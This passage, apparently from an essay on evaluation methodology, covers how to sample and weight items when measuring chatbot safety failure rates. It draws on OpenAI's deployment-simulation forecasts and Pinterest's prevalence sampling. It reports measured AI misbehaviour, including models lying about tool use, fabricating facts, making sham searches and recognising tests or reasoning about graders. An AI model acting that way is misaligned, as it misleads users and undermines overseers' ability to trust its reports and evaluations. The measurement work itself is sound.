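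On DICES, with noise in 30% of the weaker model's answers, majority-vote accuracy needed 5,000 labels, with 40 raters per conversation. The average difference between distributions needed 1,000 labels, with 100 raters per conversation. The first result seems to contradict Dorner and Hardt, but this simulation also takes a majority vote of 40 answers from each model per conversation. Having more raters and model answers per conversation makes both the labels and the models' answers more stable. DICES also has three possible labels instead of two.

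With 100 raters per conversation, 1,000 labels cover only 10 conversations. That is enough to detect noise that the researchers spread at random over all the answers. But a real chatbot may be safe on most subjects and fail on requests about self-harm, and a set of 10 conversations may not include any such requests. Statistical significance in the simulation is therefore a poor guide to how many items a safety benchmark needs.

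The number of labels needed also varies between datasets. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) gives results for two hate speech datasets with 20% noise, again scored by the average difference. One needed 200 labels with one rater per item, while the other needed 10,000 with 100 raters per item.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion. Its models predicted disagreement moderately well from the items alone, but often underestimated it where annotators formed opposing camps, which is where extra annotators would be most useful. A benchmark builder could instead collect three labels for every output and add annotators only where the three differ, but this would also miss many contested items. If 30% of people would consider an output unsafe,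 three randomly chosen annotators will all give it the same label 37% of the time.

### A sample that is half ambiguous

Some researchers who study ambiguity oversample ambiguous items. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested language models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent broke a written safety policy. Most of the test cases came from ASSEBench, where each safety record has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call an item ambiguous if the two labels differ. About 10% of ASSEBench is ambiguous, but they sampled 150 ambiguous and 150 clear items, so an ambiguous item was nine times as likely to be chosen as a clear one. A sample of 300 in the natural proportions would have had only about 30 ambiguous items, too few for a reliable comparison.

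They then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the beginning, and counted how many verdicts changed. To allow for randomness in the models, they subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when they repeated the same prompt. Moving the exceptions changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that rate. A changed verdict on an ambiguous item may reflect real uncertainty, but on a clear item it is an error by the judge. For the four small judges in the main experiment, rewriting changed 2.7% to 6.5% of verdicts on clear items, again beyond the rate for repeated prompts.

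Figures for the whole sample depend on its composition. Suppose one judge errs on 20% of ambiguous items and 5% of clear ones, and another errs on 10% and 7%:

| | Errors on ambiguous items | Errors on clear items | Balanced set (50% ambiguous) | Natural mix (10% ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Judge 2 | 10% | 7% | 8.5% | 7.3% |

Judge 1 makes fewer errors than judge 2 in the natural mix, but the balanced set nearly doubles judge 1's error rate and makes judge 2 look better. The balanced set is also misleading about where judge 1 needs work, because only a fifth of judge 1's errors on that set are on clear items, compared with more than two thirds in the natural mix.

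The same caution applies to one of Weng and colleagues' results. After a rewrite that kept the policy's meaning, between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear items. Clear items make up about 90% of ASSEBench, so their share of the changed verdicts would probably be higher in the full benchmark. The rates for clear items alone do not depend on the mix of items, and a reader who knows the rate for each group can calculate the average for any mix. Even the natural mix describes only ASSEBench, not the work that agents do for real users.

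### Whether to add contested items

Contested items show where the policy is incomplete. The DICES annotators who objected to a change of subject exposed a question that the rules did not answer. A set of only obvious refusals and obvious violations would not have revealed it. Tian and colleagues include extra edge cases and rare content in Pinterest's expert-labelled set. They accept that the set does not represent the platform's content, and they measure how far it differs.

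Contested items also show whose views a majority vote discards. Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group in DICES and compared them with rules for the overall majority. Most groups had distinct rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The researchers suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. This protects minorities, but each added group makes the standard stricter, and the resulting failure rate is hard to compare with one based on majority votes.

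Excluding contested outputs also affects the score. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) takes the majority verdict of several language models on an agent's behaviour and excludes outputs without a majority from its main results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are clearly unsafe and another 100 have no majority. The failure rate is 5.6% if the builder drops the 100, 5% if they all count as safe and 15% if they all count as unsafe. Publishing the last two figures would show how much the failure rate depends on the contested outputs.

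The main argument against filling a set with contested items is that they are often borderline. In ASSEBench this is true by definition, because an ambiguous item is one that a strict reader would fail and a lenient reader would pass. Raters all give the same label to obvious harms, such as a working recipe for nerve gas. If a builder ranks outputs by the entropy of five raters' answers, a 3–2 split scores 0.97 bits, a 4–1 split 0.72 and a unanimous verdict 0. The worst failures then rank at the bottom with ordinary harmless replies, and a system that produced more of these failures could get the same score as before.

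Contested items are also inefficient for ranking safety judges by the majority label. In Dorner and Hardt's formula, the better judge's average advantage per item is 0.9ε when annotators give the correct label 95% of the time, but only 0.2ε when they give it 60% of the time, where ε is the difference in the judges' accuracy. If that difference is the same on both kinds of item, a builder would need about 20 times as many contested items to rank two judges with the same reliability. Using items on which systems disagree, by contrast, reduces the number of items needed.

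The builder of a chatbot benchmark can fix only the prompts. Even if annotators disagreed about one chatbot's reply, another chatbot may respond to the same prompt with a clear refusal or an obvious violation. In a benchmark for safety judges, the outputs are fixed, so contested items stay contested for every judge unless the policy or the annotators change.

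## Sampling items by how often they occur in use

An evaluation set built from contested cases contains far more of them than ordinary use does. To measure how often a chatbot fails its users, a builder needs a frequency-weighted set instead, such as a random sample of real conversations. The builder first has to choose a unit, because a rate per message can differ greatly from a rate per conversation, per user or per view.

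### Messages, conversations, users and views

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. The rates per user are higher because one such message is enough for a user to count, however many other messages that person sends. The figures for suicide, 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users, are not comparable with each other because the first includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the second includes only explicit signs of planning or intent.

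These rates describe what users write, but the choice of unit affects rates of unsafe responses in the same way. It can change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose two chatbots, P and Q, get the same amount of use. P gives five unsafe replies in each of ten conversations, each with a different user. Q gives one unsafe reply in each of 20 conversations, which involve only four users.

| Unit | Total | Unsafe for P | Unsafe for Q |
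|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 5,000 | 50 (1.0%) | 20 (0.4%) |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 20 (2.0%) |
| Users | 400 | 10 (2.5%) | 4 (1.0%) |

Q looks safer per reply and per user, and P looks safer per conversation. All six percentages are correct. A developer worried about how many people ever receive an unsafe reply should count users, though that count does not show that each of Q's four users had five bad conversations.

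Social media companies usually count views. Meta explains that people may see a post that breaks its rules a million times or not at all, so the number of such posts says little about their effect. Google's *Transparency Report* uses a similar measure for YouTube. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence on a given day as

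θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views of item j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. This is the weighted failure rate R with each item's share of all views as its weight. If one post out of ten breaks the rules and gets 9,000 of 10,000 views, prevalence is 10% by posts and 90% by views. For fake accounts, however, Meta counts accounts as a share of monthly active users, because it assumes that they do harm even if nobody looks at them.

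A chatbot's reply normally has one reader, so counting views would be much the same as counting replies. Whether to sample replies or conversations still matters. If a builder draws user messages at random and judges the reply to each, a conversation with 40 user messages has 20 times as many chances to enter the sample as one with two.

### How many conversations a rate requires

In the invented pool of 100,000 conversations, each with one response to judge, system A fails on 160 and system B on 140. A random sample of 1,000 conversations contains, on average, 1.6 failures of A and 1.4 of B. The sample has about a one in five chance of containing no failures of A.

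Let p be the true failure rate, n the number of sampled conversations and k the number of failures among them. The estimate of p is k/n, and its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rare failure, an error of 0.1 percentage points could be enormous or trivial depending on p, so it is more useful to divide the standard error by p:

relative SE = √((1 − p)/(np))

To find the sample size for a relative standard error of 10%, set this to 0.1, square both sides and solve for n:

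n = (1 − p)/(0.01p)

For A, p = 0.0016, so n = 0.9984/0.000016 = 62,400. For B, the same calculation gives about 71,300. Because 1 − p is close to 1, np is close to 100 in both cases. A builder therefore needs about 100 failures to reach this precision, whatever the rate. The 95% confidence interval will still extend about 20% on either side of the estimate.

The formula treats the pool as a small part of much larger traffic, and developers usually care about the larger traffic. If the builder only wanted to know A's rate in these 100,000 conversations, a sample of about 38,400 would be enough, because it would cover a large part of the pool.

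Showing that B is safer than A takes a larger sample. If both systems respond to the same conversations, the difference of 0.02 percentage points depends only on the disputed ones, which make up 0.1% of the pool. The standard error of the difference is then about √(0.001/n) for n conversations. With 100,000 conversations, it is about 0.01 percentage points, half the difference. If each system responded to a separate random sample, each sample would need about 300,000 conversations for the same precision. Sharing items cuts the number of responses to judge by two thirds.

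GPT-5.4's production rate for disallowed sexual content is 110.2 per 100,000 turns, and measuring it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 91,000 replies. For self-harm, at 3.7 per 100,000, the same precision takes about 2.7 million. A benchmark builder can reduce these numbers by oversampling likely failures and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

Automatic judges make large samples practical to grade, but a larger sample does not correct the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, it adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 replies, nearly three times GPT-5.4's measured rate for self-harm. The same rate of false alarms would hardly affect a failure rate of 17% on a set of difficult prompts.

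### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before a release, a developer has no real conversations with the new model to sample. Williams and colleagues get round this by replaying conversations that users had with its predecessor, a method they call deployment simulation. For GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, it works as follows:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
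2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for every category of misbehaviour, including any new ones, and have the judge label each reply. The share of replies it flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
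5. After release, apply the same judge and instructions to GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

The last step gives the method an advantage over most benchmarks, because anyone with access to the traffic can check whether the forecast was right. That check does not test the judge, which in this study was GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions. If the judge missed half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast could still look accurate.

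The simulation also replaces only one reply. The earlier replies in the prefix come from the old model, and the user might have written different messages in response to the new one. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4's first weeks in use and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content and similar harms, such as hate, help with violent crime or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly cover misleading the user, for example by inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

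The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts.

### Simulation against prompts from past failures

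Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For each release, they checked whether each method correctly predicted if a kind of failure would become more or less common. The simulation's predictions were correct 92% of the time, and those based on the Challenging Prompts were correct 54% of the time.

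Both figures cover only nine categories of disallowed content, because the Challenging Prompts do not cover the others. Three releases give 27 cases, and the headline counts only the 13 in which the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5:

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
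| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Neither method did much better than chance on the smaller changes. Developers care more about the larger ones, but they cannot know in advance which changes will be large.

The evidence on the larger changes is also limited. The two methods gave different results in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these concern extremism, where every model scored 0.0% on the Challenging Prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as wrong. That is fair, because a test that no model fails cannot detect a change. But without these three ties, the simulation is right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

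For larger changes across all the tracked categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions the 20 categories but doesn't say that the 92% figure it gives covers only nine of them.

The simulation can also forecast the rate itself, which the Challenging Prompts cannot do directly. To get a comparable forecast from the prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category relating three earlier models' scores on them to those models' production rates. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so this method forecast only 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

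The simulation's forecast was better in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). It had been better in eight (p = 0.006) before the team corrected a mistake in the estimates from the Challenging Prompts. Because they found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, they say the final result should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis. The fitted lines are also a weak form of the alternative, since there were only three earlier models per category.

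### Simulation against assuming no change

A developer that already measures failures in production has a simpler option, which is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The simulation did not beat this overall. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse, with a p-value of 0.66. The table shows some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 turns:

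| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that assuming no change would have missed. But for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a fall and the rate rose, so the old rate was the closer estimate.

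The score used for this comparison is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were correct. If K of N replies fail and the forecast is p, it is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))/N

Lower scores are better. Common failures affect the average much more than rare ones, so the overall result depends heavily on a few categories. The simulation's largest loss, on fabricated facts, roughly cancelled its largest gain, on lying about tools. Across the 11 categories of disallowed content and similar harms, the simulation did better in seven, and the two methods' total scores were almost equal.

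Williams and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they separated the categories by how much the real rate changed. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The simulation's errors are often larger than a small change between models, so it is most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the last.

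This result shows only that replaying the conversations with the new model added little on average for this release. It is not evidence against frequency-weighted sampling, because the old model's rate also comes from a random sample of real use. However, the old rate cannot be used to predict failures that the old model never had.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly reflects those differences will have a high correlation.

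### Why calculator hacking was so far off

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the sham browser searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. An error this large could hide a serious problem, and Williams and colleagues accept that it limits how far anyone can rely on the current method.

To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because this test used the correct model and mix of conversations, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, which it says it has since fixed.

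Tool use remains hard to replay because a web search today returns different results from one last month, and a coding agent may change files that no longer exist in the same form. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave that model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

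They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of this help. A stronger model might still notice the difference, and a realistic continuation does not guarantee an accurate failure rate.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two models in this way requires less accuracy than forecasting how often either will fail.

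The mix of conversations also matters, although it caused smaller errors here. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes OpenAI made to the product may explain some of this variation. The team sampled from a long period and now thinks that using only the most recent traffic might have been better.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its failure rate on the test won't match its failure rate in real use, however well the builder chose the items. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as coming from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The conventional tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

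The model's written reasoning mentioned oversight (for example, what a grader might want) in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. In the conventional tests, the rate ranged from 0.8% to 76%.

These results support using real conversations, but not specifically sampling them by frequency. The conventional tests in the comparison did not include the Challenging Prompts, which also come from real users. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests it builds from production traffic are not easily recognised as tests. A set of real conversations on which systems disagree might therefore be just as hard to recognise, though the study did not test one.

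The results also come from GPT-5.2, and newer models pay more attention to whether they are being tested. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI's own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes still more signs of this behavior. Such models may detect details in a simulated tool's output that GPT-5.2 would miss.

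Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about oversight. They respected warnings more often in production than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for ranking the models even though the failure rates did not match those in production.

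### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, whose contributors agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply, and compared the failure rates with those in production. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates from recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

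An average error of 2.44 is small enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but too large to show that a new model has become 50% worse. In a longer analysis with five models, Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) found that 95% of the estimates from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

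WildChat dates from April 2023 to May 2024, and people now use chatbots differently. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The ChatGPT sample consists of randomly chosen messages, so long conversations count for more, while each WildChat conversation counts once.

The estimates were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour that mainly concern agents, such as falsely promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. The exact multiple is hard to interpret because it cannot be on the same scale as the average error of 3.6-fold that they give for all types of misleading behaviour. In a separate statistical test, the agent-related estimates were also significantly worse.

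Outside researchers also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, even though this reasoning helps the judge decide whether the model knew it was misleading the user. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold for misleading behaviour, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

Because WildChat is public, it can serve as a shared evaluation set for models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of its prompts and used GPT-5.4 to check each reply for anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates high-stakes scenarios. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

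This agreement is surprising because WildChat contains mostly everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may predict dangerous ones, or that Petri's overall score also mostly reflects everyday failures. If the second explanation is correct, the agreement provides little evidence about rare, severe harm. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but the second judge was also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

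### Private, filtered and outdated traffic

A company that samples its own traffic gets the most relevant items, but other companies cannot run their models on them. If each company instead publishes a failure rate from its own traffic, the rates are not comparable, even if all the judges are perfect. Suppose two companies use the same model, which fails on 1% of requests about self-harm and 0.01% of all others. If requests about self-harm make up 0.1% of one company's traffic and 1% of the other's, the companies will report about 11 and 20 failures per 100,000 requests. The second company's product appears almost twice as unsafe only because a larger share of its requests are about self-harm.

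Even OpenAI's sample does not cover all of ChatGPT's use. It leaves out users who have not allowed the company to use their data for improving its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If a share f of all traffic is missing, the overall failure rate is

p = (1 − f)p₁ + fp₂

where p₁ is the rate in the traffic that remains and p₂ is the rate in the missing part. If a fifth of the traffic is missing and fails three times as often as the rest, the true rate is 1.4 times the measured one. People may well prefer a temporary chat for a sensitive question, so a difference of this kind is plausible. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal it, because Williams and colleagues apply the same filters before and after release.

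Old traffic also contains few requests for tasks that only a new model can do, because users rarely asked earlier chatbots for things they could not do. A larger sample of the same traffic would not fix this. Williams and colleagues caution that their results for the GPT-5 series, whose models are fairly similar, are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

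OpenAI is also assessing its own method. It owns the traffic, trained the models and the judge, and employs the researchers, and nobody outside the company can repeat the main comparison. The researchers did register their forecasts publicly, report that the simulation predicted no better than an assumption of no change, and correct two errors that had made the simulation look better. These steps make selective reporting less likely, but they do not replace an independent check of the traffic and the judge's labels.

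Sheahan and Carroll propose that AI companies help validate newer public datasets, collected from consenting users, by comparing them with private traffic. Outsiders would still have to trust the companies' comparison, but they could then run any model on the same conversations, choose their own judge, and use a published estimate of how far the results are likely to differ from real use.

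## Oversampling likely failures and weighting them back

Measuring system A's failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 62,400 randomly chosen conversations, nearly all of them harmless. A builder who has some idea which conversations are likely to be failures can use far fewer labels by sampling those conversations more heavily and giving each one less weight in the estimate. This gives an unbiased estimate only if every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample.

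### Dividing by the inclusion probability

As before, uᵢ is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one. Let πᵢ be item i's inclusion probability, which is its chance of entering the sample. Inverse-probability weighting divides each sampled item's verdict by this chance. For a pool of N items, the estimated failure rate is

R̂ = (1/N) Σ uᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the sampled items only. If an item had a 1 in 50 chance of entering the sample, it counts as 50 items.

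Item i adds uᵢ/πᵢ to the sum if it is sampled, which happens with probability πᵢ, and adds nothing otherwise. On average it adds πᵢ × uᵢ/πᵢ = uᵢ, so the average of R̂ over all possible samples is (1/N) Σ uᵢ, the true failure rate in the pool. The inclusion probabilities cancel, so the builder can base them on any guess about where the failures are. A bad guess makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The same correction works for the many responses a model might give to a single prompt, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

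Weighting can't correct for items with an inclusion probability of zero, because they never enter the sum. The correction therefore doesn't work for a set made of the k most disputed items, which is how Rubinstein and colleagues choose theirs. The chosen items have an inclusion probability of 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. All the others have a probability of 0, and we can't estimate how many of them are failures by weighting the chosen items.

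Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, give the size of the error. The estimate is too low by

(1/N) Σ uᵢ

where the sum now runs over the items that could not enter the sample. If a builder labels only the 100 conversations on which systems A and B disagree, the estimate for A is 60/100,000, or 0.06%. The missing 0.10 percentage points are the 100 shared failures.

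A builder can avoid this by making the selection partly random. Farquhar and colleagues suggest usually taking the item with the highest score but sometimes drawing one at random from the whole pool. The builder can also turn the scores into selection probabilities, so that high-scoring items are likely to be chosen and low-scoring ones still can be. Either way, the builder has to record the probabilities when drawing the sample. Nobody can reconstruct them for prompts that red-teamers invented or that engineers saved because an earlier model misbehaved.

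### A detector that flags 2,000 conversations

In the invented pool of 100,000 conversations, system A fails on 160. Suppose a lightweight detector flags 2,000 of them, including 150 of A's failures. The other 98,000 conversations contain the remaining 10. The builder can label 2,000 conversations and draws 1,000 at random from each group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 98,000 |
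| Labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1/2 | 1/98 |
| Each failure found counts as | 2 | 98 |
| Failures expected in the sample | 75 | 0.1 |

If the builder finds 75 failures in the flagged group and none in the unflagged group, the raw failure rate is 75/2,000, or 3.75%, which is 23 times the true rate of 0.16%. The weighted estimate is (75 × 2)/100,000, or 0.15%. One failure among the 1,000 unflagged conversations would raise the estimate to (150 + 98)/100,000, or about 0.25%.

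The sample contains no unflagged failures about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then usually slightly too low. When it does contain one, the estimate is much too high. These errors balance out over many samples, but a builder who draws only one sample is left with one of them.

Even if a sample of the unflagged conversations contains no failures, all 98,000 could still contain as many as 290 at the 95% confidence level, which would bring the total failure rate to 0.44%. The usual standard error formula leaves out this uncertainty because it gives a group with no observed failures a standard error of zero.

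Even so, the weighted estimate is much better than one from a uniform sample of the same size. Its relative standard error is 21%, compared with 55%, and a uniform sample would need about 12,600 labels to match it. How the builder divides the labels between the groups makes a large difference:

| Division of 2,000 labels | Flagged | Not flagged | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | about 40 | about 1,960 | 55% |
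| In proportion to failures | 1,875 | 125 | 55% |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21% |
| Neyman allocation | 695 | 1,305 | 20% |

It may seem natural to put 94% of the labels where 94% of the failures are, but this is no better than uniform sampling. With only 125 labels for the unflagged group, each failure found there would count as 784. Neyman allocation, a classical rule from survey sampling, gives group h a number of labels

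mₕ ∝ Nₕσₕ

where Nₕ is the size of the group and σₕ is the standard deviation of the verdicts within it. For verdicts of 0 or 1 with a failure rate f, σ is √(f(1 − f)), which is close to √f when failures are rare. The flagged conversations fail 735 times as often as the others, but the rule samples them only about 26 times as heavily.

The same applies to individual items. Let fᵢ be the chance that item i is a failure, and qᵢ the chance that a given draw picks it. If the builder can draw an item more than once, the variance of the estimate increases with Σ fᵢ/qᵢ. Under uniform sampling, every qᵢ is 1/N, so the sum is N Σ fᵢ. If qᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, each of the N terms equals Σ fᵢ, so the sum is the same. It is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to √fᵢ.

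Labelling only the 2,000 flagged conversations would also give 0.15%. That is closer to the true rate than most weighted estimates, because the detector misses only 10 failures. But the builder would have no evidence of this, because the result would be the same if the detector missed 500.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest uses this kind of weighting every day to estimate the prevalence of policy violations by views. In the system that Dobi and colleagues describe, post j gets the sampling weight

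wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν (sⱼ^γ + ε)

where Cⱼ is its number of views and sⱼ is a risk score from the company's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk matter, and the small positive number ε keeps every post's chance above zero. In production both exponents are 1, so the weight is roughly views times risk. A post without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new posts can enter the sample.

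The chance that a draw picks post j is its share of the total weight, pⱼ = wⱼ/Σwₖ. A language model then labels the sampled posts. The risk score affects only which posts it sees, and never counts as a label. With Yⱼ = 1 for a post that breaks the policy and 0 for any other, the estimated prevalence is

θ̂ = Σ(CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ) / Σ(Cⱼ/pⱼ)

where both sums run over the sampled posts. This is a ratio version of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which divides by the chance of each draw instead of the inclusion probability. With Pinterest's production settings, Cⱼ/pⱼ is proportional to 1/(sⱼ + ε). The views cancel, so a post with a risk score of 0.5 has a weight of about 2 and a post with a score of 0.01 has a weight of about 100.

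A few very large weights can dominate the result. To detect this, Pinterest calculates the effective sample size

ESS = (Σaⱼ)²/Σaⱼ²

where aⱼ = Cⱼ/pⱼ. If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of labels. If 99 posts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it is about 4.

Effective sample size does not account for where the failures are. In the detector example, the weights of 2 and 98 give an effective sample size of 1,041, although the estimate is as precise as one from 12,600 uniformly sampled conversations. Pinterest therefore also tracks how many violating posts each sample contains. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that had become much less accurate, the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the effective sample size did not fall. The estimate remained unbiased, as expected from theory.

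They also simulated different values of γ, which sets how heavily sampling relies on the risk score, using 10,000 labels and 300,000 posts, of which about 0.5% broke the policy. Raising γ from 0 (sampling by views alone) to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling by views alone would need roughly 3.4 times as many labels to match that precision. With γ = 2, the interval was about 15% narrower still. With γ = 4, violating posts made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1, and wider than with no risk score, because a few posts with very low scores and very large weights determined each estimate.

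In production, using the risk score made violating posts 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as common in the samples for three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. The simulation with γ = 4 shows that these multiples do not measure how many fewer labels are needed.

Pinterest also reuses the labels from its daily samples in experiments that show different users different versions of the product. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sort posts into buckets by model score and use the daily sample to estimate the share of each bucket that belongs to a category. They then weight these shares by the proportion of each version's views that fall into each bucket, so a new experiment needs no new labels. In about 300 audits, this method's 95% confidence interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time.

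The shortcut assumes that posts with the same score are equally likely to belong to the category in every version. In one experiment, filters reduced the prevalence of two categories by 19.4% and 23.5% according to direct labelling, but by 27.0% and 36.0% according to the shortcut. Chance may explain part of the gap. A benchmark builder who applied each bucket's old failure rate to a new system would make the same assumption, but inverse-probability weighting of new labels does not need it.

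### Correcting for the judge's errors

Weighting corrects for how the builder chose the items, but not for wrong labels. Let r be the share of unsafe items that the judge catches and f its false positive rate, which is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags. If the true prevalence is θ, the judge on average reports

θ_L = rθ + f(1 − θ)

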